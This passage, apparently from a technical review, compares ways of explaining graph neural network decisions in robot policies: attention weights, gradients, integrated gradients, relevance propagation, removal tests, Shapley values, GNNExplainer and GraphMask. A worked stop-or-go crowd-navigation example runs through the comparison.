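For GAT, GATT accounts for about 72% of the variation in output changes, a large improvement over averaging, which accounts for about 3%. For GATv2, GATT accounts for about 1%. These percentages are squared correlations, which measure the share of the variation that a straight line accounts for.

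Shin and colleagues conclude that attention-based GNNs "are indeed highly explainable" once the weights are combined properly. Their figures support this for GAT, but not for attention networks in general. The result for scaled dot-product attention is especially relevant to robots because Liu and colleagues use that type. Liu and colleagues also use eight heads in their first stage. In Shin and colleagues' tests on three-layer GATs, increasing the number of heads from one to eight lowered GATT's correlation from 0.86 to 0.70 on Cora and from 0.85 to 0.60 on Pubmed, another citation graph.

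Shin and colleagues defend the claim with a different measure, which they consider the most important in practice. It is the probability that an edge whose weakening changed the predicted class has a higher score than an edge whose weakening did not. Guessing gives 0.5. On Cora with GATv2, GATT reaches 0.96 and averaging reaches 0.62. GATT therefore seems able to pick out the few edges that can overturn a decision, which is often what an engineer wants to know when a robot stops. Part of this success may come from distance, since edges close to the explained node tend to have both higher GATT scores and larger effects. Shin and colleagues compared GATT with averaging and random scores, but not with a score based on distance alone.

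The rest of the ranking can also be unreliable even when this measure is high. On Pubmed with two-layer GATv2, GATT scores 0.997 at picking out the decisive edges, yet the rank correlation between its scores and the changes in probability is −0.03. An explanation that names only the top entity might therefore still be right, but a list of five entities in order of importance would not be reliable.

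Shin and colleagues suggest that GATv2 gives weaker results because GAT ranks nodes in the same order whichever node receives their messages, which makes its weights more predictable. They didn't test this. If they are right, the limitation that Brody and colleagues removed also makes attention easier to interpret, and a more capable policy may have less informative weights. Results on a synthetic task are consistent with this. The correct explanation in that task is the path from an infected node to the node being classified, and a score of 1 is a perfect match. The three-layer GATv2 network classified 99.9% of test nodes correctly, against 92.7% for GAT, but GATT scored 0.86 on GATv2 and 0.998 on GAT. The seven other explainers all scored below 0.86 on the same GATv2 network.

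The way Shin and colleagues weaken an edge may also have affected the results. They set its raw score to zero before the softmax. This keeps the edge in the graph and the weights summing to one, so the network receives a less unusual input than it would if the edge were removed. But an edge with a raw score of zero still receives attention. In the stop-or-go example, the cart's unnormalised attention is 1, which is exp(0), so its raw score is already zero. The test would therefore show no effect for the cart, although it contributes −0.10 to the sum. If the three unnormalised values were 12, 6 and 2 instead of 6, 3 and 1, the weights and the decision would be the same, but the test would halve the cart's unnormalised attention and raise the score for stopping from 0.26 to 0.34.

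A negative raw score is a bigger problem, because setting it to zero strengthens the edge. In GAT, LeakyReLU is the last step and shrinks negative scores towards zero, so the effect should be small. GATv2 does not apply LeakyReLU last, so its raw scores can be strongly negative, and setting one to zero could give substantial weight to a neighbour that originally had almost none. That would lower the correlation for reasons unrelated to how well attention explains the original output. This is a conjecture, but it means neither the 0.85 nor the 0.10 is a pure measure of faithfulness.

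### The dispute in language processing

Researchers in language processing had already argued about whether attention explains a model's output. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace studied networks that read a text word by word and then use attention to combine the words' vectors. They found that attention weights often had little correlation with other importance scores, such as the change in the output when a word is left out. They could also often find different attention weights that left a prediction almost unchanged.

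In the stop-or-go example, the same search can find weights of 0 for pedestrian A, 0.52 for pedestrian B and 0.48 for the cart. These give 1.04 − 0.48 = 0.56, the same sum as the original weights, so the robot still stops even though A has dropped from first place to last. If such different weights can produce the same decision, it is hard to see why the original weights should count as the reason for it.

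Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in the same year with *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that Jain and Wallace had altered the attention weights separately for each prediction while leaving the rest of the network alone. A trained network computes all its attention weights with one learned function, so it cannot vary them this way. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained whole networks to copy the original predictions with attention as different as possible. They then put the attention weights into a simpler model, which performed worse with the altered weights than with the original ones. This suggests that the original weights contained information about which words mattered for the task. They also proposed first training the network with equal weights for every word. If it does just as well, there is little reason to look for an explanation in the attention.

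Both sides have a point, and they are partly answering different questions. Wiegreffe and Pinter show that attention can contain useful information about a task, but not that the word with the largest weight made the largest difference to a particular output. The other side's evidence, a low correlation between attention weights and another importance score, shows only that the two methods disagree, and the other method could be the one at fault.

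Most of this also applies to graphs, because a graph attention layer computes the same kind of weighted sum. In the networks that Jain and Wallace studied, each word's vector already contained information from the words around it, just as a pedestrian's vector does after one layer of message passing. One advantage of a sparse graph over a text is that the robot's computation graph already rules some entities out.

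### Attention and human gaze

*Robot Navigation in Crowds by Graph Convolutional Networks* contains the most direct comparison between a robot's attention and a person's. Participants used a joystick to steer through recorded crowds of real pedestrians, shown from above on a screen, while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. For each moment, the researchers placed a smooth bump (a Gaussian with a standard deviation of two degrees of visual angle) on every point the participant had looked at within a tenth of a second. Each pedestrian's weight was the height of the combined bumps at their position, scaled so that all the weights summed to one. The researchers then used about 1,700 pairs of scenes and weights to train a small GNN to predict gaze from everyone's positions and velocities.

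A figure in the paper shows the predicted weights as circles around the people, with larger circles for larger weights. In the scene, two people walking left block the way to the goal, and the participant avoids them by following someone walking right. The largest circles surround the two people to avoid and the one to follow, so the picture looks convincing.

The researchers also compared three sets of weights with the recorded gaze. They used the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of shares is from another. For human weights pⱼ and model weights qⱼ, it is commonly defined as

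KL = Σⱼ pⱼ log(pⱼ / qⱼ)

It is zero if the two sets are identical and grows the more they differ. The distance weights come from a fixed formula that gives a person at distance d a weight proportional to exp(−d²/2).

| Weights | KL divergence from gaze | Correlation with gaze |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on gaze | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| SARL's learned self-attention | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| Distance formula | 0.99 | 0.61 |

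The network trained to match gaze does best, as expected. More surprisingly, SARL's attention weights resemble human gaze only slightly more than those from a formula that does not use people's walking direction, even though SARL learned its weights by training on navigation.

Agreement with human gaze measures only plausibility. The table compares a robot's attention weights with where people looked, and neither depends on how the robot's output would change if a pedestrian were absent. SARL could rely heavily on a pedestrian whom the participants hardly noticed, in which case its weights should differ from their gaze. Gaze also does not fully show what the participants considered, since people can track a pedestrian in their peripheral vision.

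The same paper reports a result that is more useful for judging faithfulness, although the researchers were comparing navigation performance. They trained the same kind of graph policy with four sets of weights for the robot's node and ran each version 2,500 times.

| Weights in the policy | Average success rate | Success rate in the densest crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on gaze | 73.5% | 45.3% |
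| Equal for everyone | 70.0% | 38.7% |
| SARL's self-attention | 67.0% | 43.1% |
| Distance formula | 66.5% | 40.5% |

This is close to the preliminary check that Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed. Equal weights did better than SARL's attention on average and came last only in the densest crowd, with about 30 people in view. A policy with equal weights has no attention ranking, because everybody is tied. Yet it steered around people well enough to reach its goal in 70% of trials, so it must have distinguished a pedestrian in its path from one walking away. It can only have done so through the messages and the layers that process them. Policies with unequal weights can use these messages and layers too, but a ranking by attention leaves them out.

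## Scoring entities by gradients and relevance

An attention weight measures how much of an entity's message gets through, but not how the output responds to it. A gradient measures that response with one derivative for each input number, which is the rate at which the output changes when that number changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Training a network already requires gradients, so standard software can compute the derivatives for every feature of every entity in one backward pass from the output to the inputs.

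### Saliency

Saliency is the simplest way to turn gradients into a ranking. If f is the stop score and xᵢ is the list of pedestrian i's features, the backward pass gives one derivative per feature. The engineer then reduces these derivatives to a single number, such as the length of the vector they form:

saliency(i) = ‖∂f/∂xᵢ‖

Baldassarre and Azizpour (2019), in *Explainability Techniques for Graph Convolutional Networks*, square this length, which doesn't change the ranking. *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) uses absolute values. Both versions discard the sign, so saliency, like an attention weight, can't distinguish reasons for a decision from reasons against it.

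In the stop-or-go example, each message is a single number. If an engineer treats the three messages as the inputs and holds the attention weights fixed, the derivative of the score with respect to each message is that message's attention weight. Saliency computed this way therefore gives the same ranking as attention and wrongly puts pedestrian A first.

Saliency also depends on units. If an engineer converts positions from metres to centimetres and adjusts the first layer to match, the robot behaves exactly as before, but every derivative with respect to position shrinks by a factor of 100. Input × Gradient cancels the units by multiplying each derivative by the value of its input. With attention fixed, it gives the three messages the same scores as weight times message. The scores' signs are worth keeping, because without them the cart would rank second among the reasons for stopping.

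### Treating attention as constant

In a trained policy, an entity's features affect its attention weight as well as its message. The derivative of the stop-or-go score with respect to entity j's raw attention score sⱼ is

∂f/∂sⱼ = αⱼ(mⱼ − m̄)

where mⱼ is the entity's message and m̄ is the weighted sum of all the messages, 0.56.

| Entity | Message × gradient, attention fixed | Derivative with respect to raw attention score |
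|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian A | 0.06 | 0.6 × (0.1 − 0.56) = −0.276 |
| Pedestrian B | 0.60 | 0.3 × (2.0 − 0.56) = 0.432 |
| Cart C | −0.10 | 0.1 × (−1.0 − 0.56) = −0.156 |

A's message slightly favours stopping, but attending more to A makes stopping less likely because it reduces the other entities' shares of attention, and B's loss matters most. If A's unnormalised attention rose from 6 to above 19, the robot would drive on.

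For a feature x of entity j, such as its distance from the robot, the full derivative has two terms:

∂f/∂x = αⱼ ∂mⱼ/∂x + αⱼ(mⱼ − m̄) ∂sⱼ/∂x

An implementation that treats attention as constant keeps only the first term. Suppose that each metre A comes closer raises A's message by 0.1 and A's raw attention score by 0.5. The first term is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 per metre, so A's approach seems to push the robot towards stopping. The second term is −0.276 × 0.5 = −0.138, which brings the total to −0.078 per metre, so A's approach actually pushes the robot towards driving on.

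An entity can even change the decision while scoring zero. Adding a pedestrian D with message 0 and unnormalised attention 10 halves all the other weights. The weighted sum falls to 0.28 and the final score to −0.02, so the robot drives on, although it would have stopped without D. With attention held fixed, D's message times its gradient is 0.

Holding attention fixed keeps the division of the weighted sum among messages exact, but the scores then show only how much each message contributed given the weights. They don't show how the weights came about, although a ranking of pedestrians is usually presented as covering both.

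### Integrated gradients

A gradient describes only tiny changes, which is a problem when an output has reached its limit. Suppose a policy adds the braking signals from two pedestrians and caps the total at 1. If each signal is 1, the robot brakes fully, and a slight change in either signal makes no difference. Both derivatives are therefore zero, so saliency and Input × Gradient give both pedestrians a score of zero.

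Integrated gradients avoids this by averaging the gradient along a path. The engineer chooses a baseline input b that stands for the absence of information. Software then computes the gradient at many points on the straight line from b to the actual input x, averages it, and multiplies each average by the distance that the feature has moved. Simpson, Millar and colleagues (2025), in *Graph-based Integrated Gradients for Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, give the formula, which for feature i is

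IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(b + t(x − b)) dt

In the braking example, with a baseline of zero for both signals, the total reaches its cap halfway along the path. Each derivative is 1 before that point and 0 after it, so each pedestrian scores 0.5. Shapley values would also give each pedestrian 0.5.

The scores always sum to f(x) − f(b), a property known as completeness. In the stop-or-go example with attention fixed and all messages zero at the baseline, f(b) is the bias, −0.3. The gradient is constant along the path, so the scores are again 0.06, 0.60 and −0.10. Their sum is 0.56, which equals 0.26 − (−0.3). Checking the sum helps catch programming errors, but it doesn't show that the division among entities is right, because giving all 0.56 to the cart would produce the same total.

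A milder form of saturation arises when an engineer explains the probability of stopping instead of the score. The logistic function multiplies every derivative by p(1 − p), where p is the probability. This factor is 0.246 at the example's score of 0.26 but only 0.0003 at a score of 8. It is the same for every entity, so the ranking within one decision doesn't change. Across time steps, however, every entity would seem unimportant when the probability was closest to 0 or 1. Explaining the score avoids this.

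### A baseline for "no pedestrian"

The usual baseline in machine learning is a vector of zeros. In an image, this is a black picture, which shows no objects. For a robot that stores people's positions relative to itself, a vector of zeros describes a motionless person of no size standing where the robot is, so integrated gradients would compare the actual scene with one in which everyone is at the robot's position. If the stop score is 3.0 in that imagined scene and 0.5 in the real one, the attributions must sum to −2.5, and the pedestrians overall count as reasons not to stop.

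Input × Gradient has a similar problem because it multiplies the gradient by the position. Suppose one pedestrian is 0.2 m ahead and another is 5 m ahead. Each extra metre of distance lowers the stop score by 2 for the near pedestrian and by 0.1 for the distant one, so their position scores are −0.4 and −0.5. The distant pedestrian ranks higher by absolute value, and both pedestrians count as evidence against stopping.

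Categorical features cause a different problem. A straight path between the codes for two kinds of node, such as block and goal in the policy of Lin and colleagues, passes through inputs that are partly one kind and partly the other. These inputs are out-of-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the training data, so the network's gradients there may mean little. Under Input × Gradient, a yes-or-no feature that codes "no" as 0 always scores zero when its value is "no", so a goal's being empty could never add to its score. Baldassarre and Azizpour coded such features as −1 and +1 to help relevance scores reach the inputs.

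Simpson and colleagues list two common alternatives to a baseline of zeros: random values from the valid range, and the actual input with random noise added. They describe the choice of baseline as an open problem. Roboticists already face it in practice, since Bissessur and colleagues applied integrated gradients to their office-localisation network. For a crowd robot, moving the pedestrian to the edge of sensor range seems more sensible than using zeros, because the score then measures the effect of the pedestrian being here rather than far away. But the straight path from baseline to input may take the pedestrian through a wall or another person, and a distant pedestrian still receives a share of attention, so this baseline isn't quite "no pedestrian" either.

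Changing the baseline can reverse a conclusion. If the stop-or-go baseline is a message of 0.5 from everyone, perhaps because that is the average in the training data, A scores −0.24, B scores 0.45 and the cart scores −0.15. A changes from a weak reason for stopping to a reason against it, because A's message contributes less to stopping than an average message does.

Simpson and colleagues compared baselines on seven graph datasets, none from robotics. They set the features of the top-ranked nodes to zero and measured how far the network's confidence in its prediction fell. With a zero baseline, confidence rose on average on all seven datasets, so the method had picked out nodes that were not supporting the prediction. This is a poor result, especially as the test also used zeros. They counted a node as important if its rescaled score was above 0.8, and the result may depend on that cut-off.

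Simpson and colleagues' method starts from the most distant node in the graph and follows the shortest path to the node being explained, using the features of real nodes along the way. On one synthetic dataset, confidence fell by 0.023 with this method and rose by 0.055 with zeros. The method would help little in a crowd policy where each person has a link only to the robot. Everyone is then the same distance from the robot's node, and the rule for choosing among equally distant nodes depends on their number of links, which is also the same for everyone.

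### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output and passes it back through the layers, dividing it at each step in proportion to what each unit contributed. If unit j computes zⱼ = Σᵢ xᵢwᵢⱼ + bⱼ, where wᵢⱼ is a learned weight and bⱼ a bias, then unit i in the layer below receives

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (xᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) Rⱼ

In the stop-or-go example, the relevance at the output is the final score, 0.26. With attention fixed, A's share is 0.06/0.26, or 23%, B's is 231%, the cart's is −38%, and the bias's is −115%. Multiplying these shares by 0.26 gives relevance scores of 0.06, 0.60, −0.10 and −0.30. Because the bias receives −0.30, the entities' scores sum to 0.56 rather than 0.26. Baldassarre and Azizpour point out that relevance assigned to biases has no interpretation, since a bias is not part of the input.

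This basic rule gives exactly the same scores as Input × Gradient in a network made only of weighted sums and units that replace negative numbers with zero, because the divisions by zⱼ cancel from layer to layer. But the shares become huge when zⱼ is close to zero, so engineers use modified rules, which give different scores. One adds a small number to the denominator. Another divides positive and negative contributions separately, and its strictest setting ignores the negative ones. That setting gives A 0.024, B 0.236 and the cart 0, so it hides the only entity that favoured driving on.

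The basic rule assumes fixed weights, but each term in an attention layer is the product of a weight and a message that both depend on the input, so an implementation must also choose how to divide relevance between them. If it passes all the relevance to the message, pedestrian D again gets zero. Positions are a separate difficulty. Ling, Yu and colleagues argue in *On Explaining Equivariant Graph Networks via Improved Relevance Propagation* that existing methods handle positional data badly in networks designed for three-dimensional graphs, and they propose a modified form of LRP for these networks.

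### Comparisons on graphs in 2019 and 2026

Baldassarre and Azizpour believed their work was the first to focus on explaining graph networks. They trained a network on artificial graphs of people, some sick and some immune, to predict who would be sick after one round of infection. A sick person infects a neighbour unless the neighbour is immune or the connection is "virtual".

For a healthy person who catches the disease, saliency gave high importance to that person's own initial health, because being sicker at the start would raise the prediction. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients, highlighted the sick neighbour but gave the connection very little importance. LRP gave positive relevance to the neighbour's sickness and to the connection being real, and negative relevance to the person's own initial health. Baldassarre and Azizpour considered the LRP explanations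 more natural, a judgement of plausibility based on individual cases rather than a measurement.

In one of their cases, a person had two sick neighbours. When the network kept only the maximum of the neighbours' messages, all three methods found just one of the two. When it summed the messages, the explanations included both. Explanations of a robot policy that takes a maximum over pedestrians could likewise credit only one of two people who are equally in the way.

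*Measuring What Matters* (Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues, 2026) made a much larger comparison, with eight explainers, ten tasks and about two million explanations. The study changed the input step by step, following each explainer's ranking, and compared the effects with those of random orders. Its "pertinence" score is the proportion of steps at which the explainer's order lowered the output more than a random order did. Random rankings should score about 0.5, or somewhat less where there are many ties.

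| Explainer | Features, classifying nodes | Edges, classifying nodes | Features, classifying edges | Edges, classifying edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Input × Gradient | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| LRP | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.58 |

Nerini and colleagues recommend Input × Gradient as the default. It took less than 0.03 seconds per explanation, while integrated gradients took roughly 100 times as long for at most a small gain. The good result for integrated gradients contrasts with Simpson and colleagues' findings, perhaps because the tests differ. Nerini and colleagues deleted edges or replaced feature values with those of real nodes, instead of setting features to zero.

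For ranking pedestrians, the edge results matter more than the feature results. Nerini and colleagues replaced each neighbour feature in all neighbours at once, so a high feature score doesn't show that an explainer found the right neighbour. Their averages also combine networks with and without attention, and none of the tasks involved a robot.

### Relevance scores for a robot's joints

Taghian Jazi (2022), in *Representation Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning algorithms in Robotic Environments*, applied LRP to graph-network policies for three simulated robots. HalfCheetah and Walker2D are two-dimensional runners with six motorised joints each, and FetchReach is an arm that moves its gripper to a goal. The graph represents the robot's body, with body parts as nodes and joints as edges that carry positions and velocities. After training, Taghian Jazi used LRP to trace each motor's torque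 back to the inputs and averaged the relevance over time steps, 20 episodes and, for the two runners, ten separately trained policies.

The torso received the most relevance in both runners, followed in HalfCheetah by the back thigh. For the arm, the goal's position received the most. These results are plausible, since the runners' reward depends on how fast the torso moves and the arm's task is to reach the goal. But the averaging may have hidden the relevance of other entities, because the algorithm adds up signed scores and a runner's torques can alternate between positive and negative. The relevance of a joint that strongly affects both halves of the stride could therefore average close to zero.

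Taghian Jazi tested the scores by training new agents with one entity's readings hidden. Performance dropped sharply without the torso or the back thigh in HalfCheetah, Walker2D could not learn without its torso readings, and the arm did much worse without the goal. Other scores failed the test. Hiding one of the arm's wrist joints made no difference, even though its score was fairly high. A second test blocked motors instead of hiding readings. Walker2D ran better than normal without its left thigh motor, even though LRP had rated that motor as important.

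Taghian Jazi concludes that LRP successfully finds the most important entities. But the new agents weren't graph networks like the original, because Taghian Jazi wanted results that didn't depend on the architecture. Their performance shows how useful an entity's readings are for learning the task. The policy that LRP explained might not have used a useful reading, or might have relied on one that a new agent can easily do without. Retraining is suited to questions about repairs, such as whether a robot can learn to cope with a broken sensor. *Explainability of deep reinforcement learning algorithms in robotic domains* (Taghian, Miwa and colleagues, 2024) proposes using the scores to reason about recovery from faults. Testing faithfulness would require hiding the torso's readings from the original trained network and measuring how its torques change.

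## Scoring entities by masking or removing them

Taghian Jazi hid readings from newly trained agents, so the test did not show which readings the original policy had used. A more direct approach is to keep the trained network, remove one entity from its input, run it again and compare the outputs. Puri and colleagues scored chess pieces this way. The approach suits entity graphs because a GNN can still run on a graph with one node removed.

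*Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes 26 explanation methods as ways to simulate removing features. The methods differ in how they remove a feature, which output they examine, and how they turn the changes into a score. In a policy with attention, how an engineer removes a pedestrian can determine whether that pedestrian is scored as a reason to stop or a reason not to.

### Leave-one-out scores

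The simplest removal score is leave-one-out. If f(G) is the stop score for the whole graph and f(G∖j) is the score without entity j, then

Δⱼ = f(G) − f(G∖j)

A positive Δⱼ means that entity j shifted the robot's decision towards stopping. With n entities, the software runs the network n + 1 times. For the crowd network, with 80 candidate actions and ten people in view, each decision takes 80 × 11 = 880 forward passes.

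Leave-one-out scores can be misleading when entities act jointly. Suppose two pedestrians each block the whole corridor. Removing either one leaves the robot standing still, so both score zero even though they are the reason it stopped. Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov (2020), in *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking*, likewise note that removing one feature at a time underestimates each feature's contribution when a network's output has saturated. Scores can also be too high. If two pedestrians block the corridor only together, removing either one frees the robot, so each gets credit for the entire stop.

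### Deleting an entity or zeroing its message

We can remove pedestrian A from the stop-or-go example in at least two ways. Deletion takes A's node out of the graph before the network runs, so the softmax divides all the attention among the remaining nodes. B and the cart have unnormalised attention of 3 and 1, which gives them weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The weighted sum is 1.5 − 0.25 = 1.25, and adding the bias gives a score of 0.95.

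Zeroing A's message leaves the attention weights at 0.6 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.1 for the cart. The sum falls from 0.56 to 0.50, and the score is 0.20.

| Entity removed | Score after deletion | Δ by deletion | Score after zeroing | Δ by zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian A | 0.95 | −0.69 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Pedestrian B | −0.357 | 0.617 | −0.34 | 0.60 |
| Cart C | 0.433 | −0.173 | 0.36 | −0.10 |

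Both methods rank B first, and B is the only entity whose removal makes the robot drive on. The methods disagree about A, which appears to have helped slightly to stop the robot when it is zeroed, but turns out to have held the robot back from stopping when it is deleted. In the deletion test, A's effect is also larger in absolute terms than B's. This is because A takes 60% of the attention but sends almost nothing, which leaves B's strong message with a weight of only 0.3.

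For a single attention layer, a short formula explains the difference. If αⱼ is the entity's weight, mⱼ its message and m̄ the weighted sum of all messages, then zeroing gives Δⱼ = αⱼmⱼ, and deletion gives

Δⱼ = αⱼ(mⱼ − m̄) / (1 − αⱼ)

The numerator is the derivative with respect to j's raw attention score, which was −0.276 for A. Dividing by 0.4 gives −0.69. Deleting A has the same effect as replacing A's message with the weighted average of the other messages, 1.25. Deletion therefore compares an entity's message with its neighbours' messages, instead of with zero as zeroing does.

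Deleting A from the graph shows what the network would have done without A, so it fits the usual meaning of "the robot stopped because of A". Zeroing A's message leaves its attention weight in place, which matches no real scene, with or without A. Zeroing is still useful to an engineer who wants to know how the weighted sum came about, but the explanation should then be about A's message rather than A itself.

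Deleting A changes only one graph at one time step, so even deletion doesn't show what would have happened in the corridor without A. The other people still follow the same paths, which may bend around A, and a network with a memory vector, such as that of Liu and colleagues, still retains information about A from earlier steps. In a block-moving task, deleting the bottom block of a stack leaves the upper blocks floating, which is an out-of-distribution input for the policy.

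Deletion and zeroing can also give different results without attention. In a layer that averages its messages, only deletion changes the number it divides by. In a one-layer network that sums its messages, the two give the same result.

Many explainers remove parts of a graph with a mask, a set of numbers between 0 and 1 that weaken its edges. If the software multiplies each message by its mask value after the softmax, a value of 0 is equivalent to zeroing, because the other neighbours' weights don't change. If it multiplies the unnormalised attention instead, a value of 0 is equivalent to deletion. In its published description, GNNExplainer applies the mask to the table of edges, which doesn't specify which method an attention layer should use. An engineer can check an implementation by setting every mask value to 0.5. In the stop-or-go example, a mask applied after the softmax halves the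 weighted sum to 0.28, and the score drops to −0.02. If the layer renormalises the attention after masking, neither number changes, because halving all three values doesn't change their proportions.

### Shapley values

Shapley values deal with joint effects by considering every order in which the entities could enter an empty graph. Each entity's score is the average change it causes on entering. Jost, Paparusso and colleagues (2026), in *Super Agents and Confounders*, give the standard formula:

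φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (|N| − |S| − 1)! / |N|! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here N is the set of all entities, S runs over the subsets that don't contain i, and v(S) is the output when the graph contains only S. The factor in front is the share of orderings of the entities in which exactly the members of S come before i.

In the stop-or-go example there are six orders. The table follows A, using deletion and leaving out the constant bias.

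| Already in the graph when A enters | Orders | Sum before | Sum after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| B | 1 | 2.000 | 0.733 | −1.267 |
| Cart | 1 | −1.000 | −0.057 | 0.943 |
| B and cart | 2 | 1.250 | 0.560 | −0.690 |

The average over the six orders is −0.25. The same calculation gives 1.35 for B and −0.54 for the cart. The three values add up to 0.56, the difference between the full score and the score of an empty graph. A softmax over no neighbours is undefined, so the example sets the sum to zero when there are no neighbours. Zeroing entities instead of deleting them gives Shapley values of 0.06, 0.60 and −0.10, because each message then adds the same amount whichever other entities are present.

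The two pedestrians who each block the corridor now share the credit equally instead of scoring zero. But an average over orders includes scenes that never occurred. A pushes the robot towards stopping when only the cart is present, by diluting the cart's message, and away from stopping when B is present. A's value of −0.25 combines both effects. The relevant change for this stop is −0.69, which is A's effect when B and the cart are both present.

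Computing exact Shapley values requires running the network once for each subset of entities. Ten entities have 1,024 subsets and 24 have almost 17 million, so software usually samples random orders of adding the entities and averages over those. Even so, Jost and colleagues restricted one of their analyses to scenes with at most 24 road users to save computation.

### GNNExplainer

GNNExplainer doesn't remove entities one at a time. It searches for a small part of the graph that supports the prediction by itself. Ying and colleagues express this with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

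MI(Y, S) = H(Y) − H(Y | S)

Y is the prediction, S is the part of the graph to keep, including its nodes' features, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. GNNExplainer looks for the S that maximizes this quantity. H(Y) is fixed for a trained network, so this means finding the subgraph that minimizes the uncertainty about the prediction.

A graph has exponentially many subgraphs, so Ying and colleagues replace the choice between keeping and dropping an edge with a sliding scale. Each edge gets a number M, and the sigmoid function σ turns M into a mask value between 0 and 1. The software multiplies the graph's adjacency matrix, the table of which nodes have an edge between them, by these values. It then runs the network and computes the loss

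−log P(y | G = A ⊙ σ(M), X)

where y is the predicted class, A is the adjacency matrix and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Gradient descent adjusts M to lower the loss while the policy's own parameters stay fixed. Two extra terms penalise the total size of the mask and push its values towards 0 or 1. At the end, the software drops the edges with low values. Because the search usually starts from random numbers, two runs may not return the same mask.

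A second mask selects features. Setting a dropped feature to zero would hide an important feature whose actual value is already close to zero, such as the sideways position of a person straight ahead. Ying and colleagues therefore replace a dropped feature with a random value Z drawn from real nodes:

X = Z + (X_S − Z) ⊙ F

where X_S holds the actual features, and F is 1 for features to keep and 0 for the rest. One explanation can thus combine two kinds of removal, one for edges and another for features.

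The engineer also has to limit the explanation's size. Ying and colleagues allowed at most 5 features. They limited explanations to 10 edges for real-world graphs and, for synthetic graphs, to the size of the pattern they had planted. Nobody knows the right size for explaining a robot's decision, so an explanation may name three entities only because somebody set the limit to three.

The loss also affects which entities can appear. Suppose the mask multiplies the three stop-or-go messages after the softmax. The score is then

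0.06a + 0.60b − 0.10c − 0.3

where a, b and c are the mask values for A, B and the cart. Raising c makes "stop" less probable, so gradient descent drives c to zero. It keeps b as long as the size penalty is moderate, and it keeps a only if the penalty is below about 0.025 per edge. The explanation is therefore pedestrian B, which is sensible. But the cart can never appear, although it pulled against the decision, because the loss rewards a mask for making "stop" as probable as possible, not for reproducing the original probability of 0.565. With B alone, the probability is 0.574 if the mask works by zeroing and 0.846 if it works by deletion. In the second case, GNNExplainer has found a graph on which the robot is much surer than it was in the corridor.

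### GraphMask and hindsight bias

A subgraph can be enough to produce a decision without being what the network used. Schlichtkrull and colleagues call this hindsight bias and demonstrate it with a simple counting task. Each graph is a star with 6 to 12 edges in several colours, and the network decides whether one specified colour is more common than another. The correct explanation follows from this rule. Their trained network classified every example correctly, so it must have counted all the edges of both colours.

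GNNExplainer recovered only 16.8% of those edges. Every edge it returned was relevant, but it left out edges that weren't needed to reproduce the answer. If the question is whether there are more black edges than blue ones and the answer is yes, a graph with a single black edge gives the same answer. An exhaustive search for the smallest sufficient subgraph recovered 16.7%, so the problem is the search objective. Integrated gradients found 93.5% of the edges, along with a few irrelevant ones.

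A crowd policy could have the same problem. Suppose a robot waits whenever more people are walking towards it than away from it, and five people are approaching while three are leaving. The smallest sufficient explanation is one approaching person, but logging that the robot waited for that person would misdescribe a decision based on counting all eight people.

GraphMask, the method of Schlichtkrull and colleagues, uses one rule for all decisions instead of a new search for each. A small network g examines the vectors of the sender and the receiver and the message between them, and decides whether to keep the message. It does this in every layer of the GNN. If g drops a message, a learned baseline vector b takes its place:

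m̃ = z·m + (1 − z)·b

where z is 1 to keep the message m and 0 to drop it. Training runs over many graphs. It minimises the number of messages that g keeps, subject to the GNN's output staying within a tolerance of the original. Since g never receives the final prediction, it can't pick whichever edge happens to suit the answer. On the colour task, GraphMask recovered all the relevant edges, and 98.8% of the edges it kept were relevant. When Schlichtkrull and colleagues fitted the gates separately for each example, the share recovered fell to 26.2%.

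The second test used a GNN that answers questions by linking names across several documents. GraphMask kept 27% of the edges, which lowered accuracy by 0.4%. It kept more edges in the bottom layer than in the others, whereas GNNExplainer gave the bottom layer only 4.3% of its total score. Removing the bottom layer lowered accuracy by 26%, while removing the top layer lowered it by 7%. This is good evidence that GNNExplainer's scores misrepresented that network, although it concerns whole layers and not individual edges.

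GraphMask uses a learned baseline because some edges matter only for normalisation. A network trained on nodes with many neighbours may become unstable when most of them disappear, even if their messages are unnecessary. Pedestrian A's edge is an example. If the baseline is close to 0.1, replacing A's message leaves the stop score almost unchanged, and GraphMask can label the edge superfluous. But deleting A raises the score from 0.26 to 0.95. The label means only that the content of A's message made no difference, so the robot might still have behaved differently if A had been absent.

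The method also requires a collection of scenes and a training run before it can explain anything. That effort is reasonable for a fleet of identical robots but high for explaining a single unexpected stop. Schlichtkrull and colleagues tested it only on artificial graphs and language tasks.

### The block-stacking robot

Lin and colleagues turned GNNExplainer's masks into sentences about a robot arm. Their fully connected graph has six nodes, for three blocks and three goals, and 15 edges. Each node has five features: its kind, three coordinates and an entry for full or empty. The policy learned from 20 demonstrations by a simple hand-written program that takes the highest block from a stack and puts it in the lowest free goal.

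The original GNNExplainer explains the class of a single node and can drop other nodes from the graph. In the arm's policy, every node is an option that the network might choose, so dropping one would change the decision being explained. Lin and colleagues therefore keep all the nodes and mask only edges and features. They look for a set of edges and features, with a limit on the number of each, that minimizes the uncertainty in the policy's two probability distributions, over objects and over goals. In one example, they display the three most important edges and the most important feature for each step of a three-block task. The explanations take the form "node i was chosen because of its relationship with nodes j, k, l", followed by the feature, such as the block's height.

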